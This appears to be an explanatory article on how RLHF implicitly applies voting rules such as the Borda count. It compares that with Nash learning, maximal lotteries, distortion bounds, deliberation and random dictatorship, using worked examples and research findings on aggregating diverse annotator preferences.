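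In tests with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features. The larger errors with more features must come from imperfect fitting or from restrictions on the scores, not from the extra features themselves, because a richer model could always give the same scores as a simpler one.

Nasipuri and colleagues try to enforce the conditions directly. Their method requires the reward to agree with every unanimous preference and as many majorities as possible, after dropping some to break any cycles. If a weighted sum can't do this, the method adds a separate correction to each answer's reward and keeps the total correction small. New answers have no corrections, so only the weighted sum can score them. The final version therefore also penalises the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong.

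They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. Each trial combined 500 randomly chosen groups, with 2,000 statements and 768 features:

| | Bradley–Terry | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences reversed | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority preferences reversed | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All of these preferences reversed | 17.51% | 1.39% |
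| Time | 50 minutes | 12 minutes |

The total fell by 16 percentage points, or 92 percent. But the test counts reversals among the same preferences the method was fitted to, and 768 features allow a very close fit to 2,000 statements. It doesn't show that the method would do better on new statements, which is what a reward model is for. The comparison also favours the method because the method directly targets the preferences in the table, while the Bradley–Terry fit is designed to predict the size of each majority. Even so, the Bradley–Terry fit reversed about one unanimous preference in 45, so the failure also happens with real opinions.

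### Should a shared assistant compromise?

None of these results shows that the Borda rule is wrong for RLHF. An assistant that gives everyone the same answer may do well to choose one that nobody strongly dislikes. In the colour example, blue is the first choice of three people but the last choice of the other two, while red is everyone's first or second choice. The Copeland rule picks blue without considering where those two people rank it. The Borda rule also respects unanimous preferences when the reward model is flexible enough.

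This defence is strongest when a single answer has to serve everyone, as with a question about a disputed moral issue. It doesn't apply as well to the Pell Grant example, where the chatbot could ask about a student's income and adjust its advice. It also doesn't justify a compromise that changes when developers sample more answers of one kind.

Another objection is that developers who wanted to stay neutral between annotators adopted the Borda count without meaning to. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) observe that many machine learning systems combine people's preferences by some voting rule, often without anyone examining whether it is a good one.

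In a 2024 position paper, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory should guide how developers handle diverse human feedback. As Procaccia and colleagues report, the paper points out that current methods implicitly use the Borda count, and it lists independence of clones among the properties a better method should have. On this view, developers should choose the voting rule openly and explain why they chose it.

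Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, worked on RLHF for some time without knowing that whole fields of economics studied the problem. In Interconnects' *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment*, he argues that researchers should make the goals of training more transparent, which could lead to better models.

To choose a voting rule openly, developers would have to disclose the rule, who the annotators were, how the answers were sampled, and whether majority labels replaced individual votes. Sampling can change the winner even with the same five people and the same Borda rule. Red wins if a third of the sampled answers say green, but blue wins if only a seventh do.

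## Can AI be aligned to comparisons without first making a ranking?

A reward model ranks answers by giving each a single score, so when the majorities form a cycle, the scores must contradict at least one majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proved that if there are no ties and no cycle, some set of scores agrees with every majority. Some researchers propose training on the comparisons directly, without scores. How much this could help depends partly on how common cycles are.

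### How often do majorities form a cycle?

Liu and colleagues assume that each annotator ranks all the answers independently of the other annotators. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. As the first section mentioned, cycles then become almost certain as the number of answers grows. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens exponentially fast, even with only three annotators.

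Three annotators can rank three answers in 216 combinations, and in 12 of these the majority preferences form a cycle. If all combinations are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate groups of three, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)<sup>10</sup>, or 44 percent. With 300 answers it is at least 99.7 percent.

The result is about a growing number of answers, although Dong and colleagues describe it as a result about a growing pool of annotators. The difference matters in the more general version, where each answer has a weight and annotators build their rankings from the top, choosing each answer from those left with probability proportional to its weight. The chance that a random annotator prefers one answer to another is then the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the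 Bradley–Terry model. A reward model could therefore represent the whole population's pairwise preferences perfectly. The cycles appear because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population, and if the weights differ, adding annotators makes them disappear. So the theorem is a good reason to distrust majority labels from small panels, but it doesn't show that scores can't represent what people in general prefer.

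Real disagreement can also produce cycles in a whole population. Liu and colleagues simulated populations in which every way of dividing people among the six rankings of three answers is equally likely, and about 6 percent had a cycle. This matches the exact probability of 1 in 16 given in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012).

Most of the votes studied had a Condorcet winner, but the share varied. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86 percent of the elections had one, and another 8 percent had an option that tied some contests but lost none. The remaining 6 percent or so must contain a cycle. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections, but in only 74 percent of 22,309 online polls, though some of the other polls may have had ties rather than cycles. Cycles are most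 likely when all the contests are close, as *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows for randomly chosen rankings. Elections also have few candidates, while a language model can write thousands of similar answers to one prompt, so cycles may be more common in comparisons of AI answers than in these votes.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured how often AI judges' comparisons of long answers formed cycles. The rate was 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5. Each rate measures contradictions within a single judge, not how often majorities of people form a cycle.

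*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, treats cycles as inconsistent labels and tries to find them before they dominate training. This is sensible if the cycles come from careless labelling, but if they come from groups with different values, it removes evidence of the disagreement.

A single score can still usefully summarize data with cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that when a judge compares every AI model with one baseline model, the ranking depends on which baseline is used. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes. One measure of agreement between the two rankings rose from 82.1 to 86.3 percent.

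### A lottery that no other lottery beats

A maximal lottery deals with a cycle by choosing an option at random. Its probabilities come from a game in which two players each name an option, and the player whose option more voters prefer wins points equal to the margin. A lottery is maximal if naming options with its probabilities guarantees a player at least an even result on average, whatever the opponent does.

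In the 60-voter cycle from an earlier section, A's margin over B is 6 votes (33 to 27), B's margin over C is 24 (42 to 18), and C's margin over A is 10 (35 to 25). If a player names the options with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, the average results are:

$$\text{against A: } 10c - 6b \qquad \text{against B: } 6a - 24c \qquad \text{against C: } 24b - 10a$$

All three are zero when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are in the ratio 24 : 10 : 6, so each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For the same votes, the balance equations of convergence voting are:

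$$62a = 33b + 25c, \qquad 51b = 27a + 42c, \qquad 67c = 35a + 18b$$

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Convergence voting | 32% | 40% | 28% |

The lottery favours A, which the Kemeny rule ranks last. Only C beats A, and an opponent who names C risks a heavy loss to B, so B's large win over C protects A. In convergence voting, the same win benefits B by moving support from C to B. Convergence scores describe where support settles. A maximal lottery's probabilities describe the safest way to play the game, so a high probability is not a sign of broad support.

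The lottery can also change abruptly. If C beat A by only 31 to 29, the lottery would give A a 75 percent chance. If two of C's supporters then switched to A, A would beat both rivals and its chance would rise to 100 percent. A's convergence score would rise only from 35.1 to 36.5 percent.

Maximal lotteries always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists, and exact duplicates don't affect them. Convergence voting guarantees neither property. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can still change a maximal lottery, however similar they are to the original.

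AI researchers have used stationary distributions too. Alpha-Rank, a method from 2019 for comparing game-playing AI systems, scores them with a Markov chain that tends to move from each system to others that beat it. In its strictest form, the size of a win doesn't matter, so the three options in this cycle would each get a score of one third.

### The same game between language models

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which uses language models as the players. Developers first train a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. It doesn't score answers individually, so it can represent a cycle. The language model then competes against versions of itself, and training moves it towards answers that the preference model predicts people would prefer. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps it close to its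 original behaviour. With perfect training and no penalty, the model's answers to a given prompt would follow a maximal lottery.

In the colour example from the previous section, where RLHF favours red, Nash learning would choose blue every time because blue beats each of the other colours 3 to 2.

Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties or a penalty, Nash learning settles on a single answer exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise it mixes at least three answers, and they describe this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. They also proved that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, quadrupling that number roughly halves the probability.

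This protects minorities only weakly. If 51 percent of people agree on the best answer, the other 49 percent have no influence, however strongly they feel. When the model does mix answers, the proportions come from the pairwise margins and needn't match the size of any group. The prediction that mixtures will be common also relies on small panels of annotators. With many annotators and different weights, the answer with the highest weight would be the Condorcet winner, and the mixture would disappear.

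### How much benefit can a rule lose?

Nash learning has a stronger justification if the goal is to maximize people's average benefit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by their distortion, which is the highest achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of what the method selects, in the worst case. A method with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half the achievable average benefit.

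They assume that each answer gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1. A person who gets $u$ from one answer and $v$ from another picks the first with probability $\sigma(\eta(u-v))$, where $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry curve and $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose what benefits them more. With enough comparisons and no penalty, the distortion of maximal lotteries is

$$D = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

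The Borda rule, which RLHF follows under simple conditions, has a distortion of at most $D^2$:

| $\eta$ | Chance of picking a benefit of 1 over 0 | Maximal lottery | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large $\eta$, Borda's distortion is at least about $\eta$, twice that of maximal lotteries. Both methods get worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who almost always picks the better answer reveals very little about how much better it is.

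The proof for maximal lotteries is short. The Bradley–Terry curve is steepest when two benefits are equal, and flattens as the difference grows. Gölz and colleagues use this to show that

$$\sigma(\eta(u-v)) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \eta\left(\tfrac{u}{4} - \ell v\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac{1}{2}}{\eta}.$$

Averaging over everyone replaces $u$ and $v$ with average benefits. A maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with any answer, including the most beneficial one, so the left side is at least zero. The best average benefit is therefore at most $D = 1/(4\ell)$ times the lottery's. A Borda winner only has to do well against the answers that developers sampled. The proof therefore applies the inequality twice, first to compare the winner with those answers and then to compare those answers with the best one, which is why $D$ is squared.

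These are worst-case results, so they don't show that Nash learning does better on a typical prompt. They also assume that one person's benefit can be compared with another's.

### Comparing the wrong answers

Gölz and colleagues proved that the penalty for straying from the original model can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with $\eta$. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee under this penalty when its result is compared with the best model that stays equally close to the original.

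Their proof uses three answers. Here is a version with $\eta = 5$:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Benefit to 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

C is clearly the best answer, but suppose the original model almost never gives it and the penalty for departing from that model prevents much change. That leaves A and B. People prefer A in 71 percent of direct comparisons, but those comparisons are rare if 99 percent of the sampled answers are C. B beats C 3.6 percent of the time and A beats C 3.2 percent of the time, so the reward model scores B higher. RLHF can therefore select B, even though its average benefit is less than a sixth of A's. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between A and B and selects A.

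The example depends on the sampled answers being very different from those the original model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. They warn that Chatbot Arena has a related weakness, because it fits the same kind of scores and compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

### What does a second comparison reveal?

No rule can guarantee a distortion below $D$ if each person makes only one comparison, however many people take part. Suppose again that $\eta = 5$. Just under 20 percent of people get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. Everyone else gets nothing from A and 0.1 from each other answer. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so A wins half of its comparisons with each rival. The rivals also tie with each other.

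The comparison data look like coin tosses, but answer A has an average benefit of 0.20, while the others average 0.08. A rule can't tell from these data which answer is A, so when there are many answers, it will usually pick a different one.

A second comparison by the same person helps because it shows which preferences go together. If each person compares one answer with two different rivals, and the two choices are independent given that person's benefits, A wins both comparisons 31 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for any other answer. We can infer from A's higher figure that a group consistently chooses it.

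To use this information, developers must record which comparisons came from the same person and choose a rule that uses those records. Borda and maximal lotteries use only the totals, so Gölz and colleagues' limit still applies to them however many comparisons each person makes. Asking someone the same question twice may not help either, because they may repeat their first answer.

Halpern and colleagues describe studies in which two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of people in a population, under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on an answer's features. Developers could then pursue goals other than the highest average benefit. One answer might give everyone a benefit of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about the worst-off would choose the first. Developers can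 also get similar information by asking people to pick the best of three answers or by measuring how long they take to decide.

### When people who disagree talk to each other

Another way to learn how strongly people feel is to let them discuss a comparison. Ye (2026) studies this in *The Power of Two*, a master's thesis at Duke University, using a different measure called metric distortion. Voters and options are points in a space, and the distance between a voter and an option represents how bad that option is for the voter. Metric distortion is the worst-case ratio between the selected option's total distance from all voters and the lowest possible total. It isn't comparable with the figures above, because distances restrict how preferences can vary between people.

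Suppose option X is at 0 on a line and Y is at 1. Fifty voters are just on X's side of the midpoint, and another 50 are at Y. The vote is tied, so a rule might pick X, even though the voters' total distance to X is about 75, compared with 25 to Y. If the rule picks Y, the mirror image of this case causes the same problem. So no rule without randomness can guarantee a distortion below 3, even with complete rankings.

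| What the rule uses | Best distortion without randomness |
|---|---|
| Complete rankings | 3 |
| Pairwise totals | between 3.11 and 3.93 |
| Pairwise totals and discussions | 3 |

The second row shows how much the guarantee weakens when rankings are reduced to a pairwise matrix. Other researchers had already designed rules that achieve a guarantee of 3 with complete rankings, and Ye proved that short discussions can recover it. For each pair of options, the protocol matches voters who disagree, and each couple chooses the option with the lower combined cost. In the example, each couple's combined cost is about 1.5 for X and 0.5 for Y, so all 50 couples choose Y. The rule then combines these choices with the original votes.

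The result assumes that the two people in each discussion always choose the option with the lower combined cost. In a real conversation, the more persuasive or stubborn person may get their way instead. But nobody has to give a numerical score, and each discussion adds only one comparison.

### Giving people a share of the influence

None of the methods so far gives each group influence in proportion to its size. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that does this by using several reward models instead of one. The method chooses the models and their weights so that their combined choices match the observed share of people who prefer each answer in every pair.

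In the colour example, one reward model with a weight of 40 percent could rank the colours red, green, blue, and another with a weight of 60 percent could rank them blue, red, green. Together they reproduce the pairwise results exactly. A chatbot could then show both answers, let users choose, or answer red 40 percent of the time and blue 60 percent.

But the pairwise results may not determine the right mixture, because different ballots can produce the same matrix. In the first section's example of this, one mixture would give A and C equally often, while the other would give B and C equally often. Records of who made which comparisons would help here too.

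A random dictatorship avoids this problem by picking a person at random for each question and giving the answer that person would choose. Nobody gains by misreporting, because a person's report matters only when that person is picked, and then an honest report gets them the answer they prefer.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a single model can match the average effect of a random dictatorship on every person, or come as close as desired. They describe a model by its impact, which is how much more or less of each feature its choices deliver than coin tosses would. Suppose a system for distributing donated food serves people with 3 more points of need, on average, but adds 2 miles of driving. Someone who values each point of need at 2 and each mile at −1 gains 4, while someone who values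 them at 1 and −2 loses 1.

Because each person's gain is a weighted sum of the features, developers can maximise the average gain while limiting how much any person or group may lose. To do this, they need to know which questions the model will face, and they can't protect anything the chosen features leave out.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also proved that when RLHF trains such a model on the same mix of questions it will face in use, the model has the same average impact as asking a random annotator each time. Minorities keep some influence because this model chooses answers with the probabilities that the scores predict, whereas the Borda result describes a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer.

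They tested these ideas on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, the Moral Machine's dilemmas for self-driving cars, and chatbot answers. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features were good but disagreed about how much they mattered. In the Moral Machine and chatbot data, people often disagreed about whether a feature was good.

In the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 annotators, RLHF, a random dictatorship, and even maximising the average gain each left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. Limits on individual losses prevented this, but stricter limits reduced the average gain more. Most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

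A random dictatorship can do arbitrarily badly when a small group strongly needs something that a large majority weakly opposes, because the majority decides almost every question. This pattern didn't arise in any of the four datasets, and the random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible average gain.
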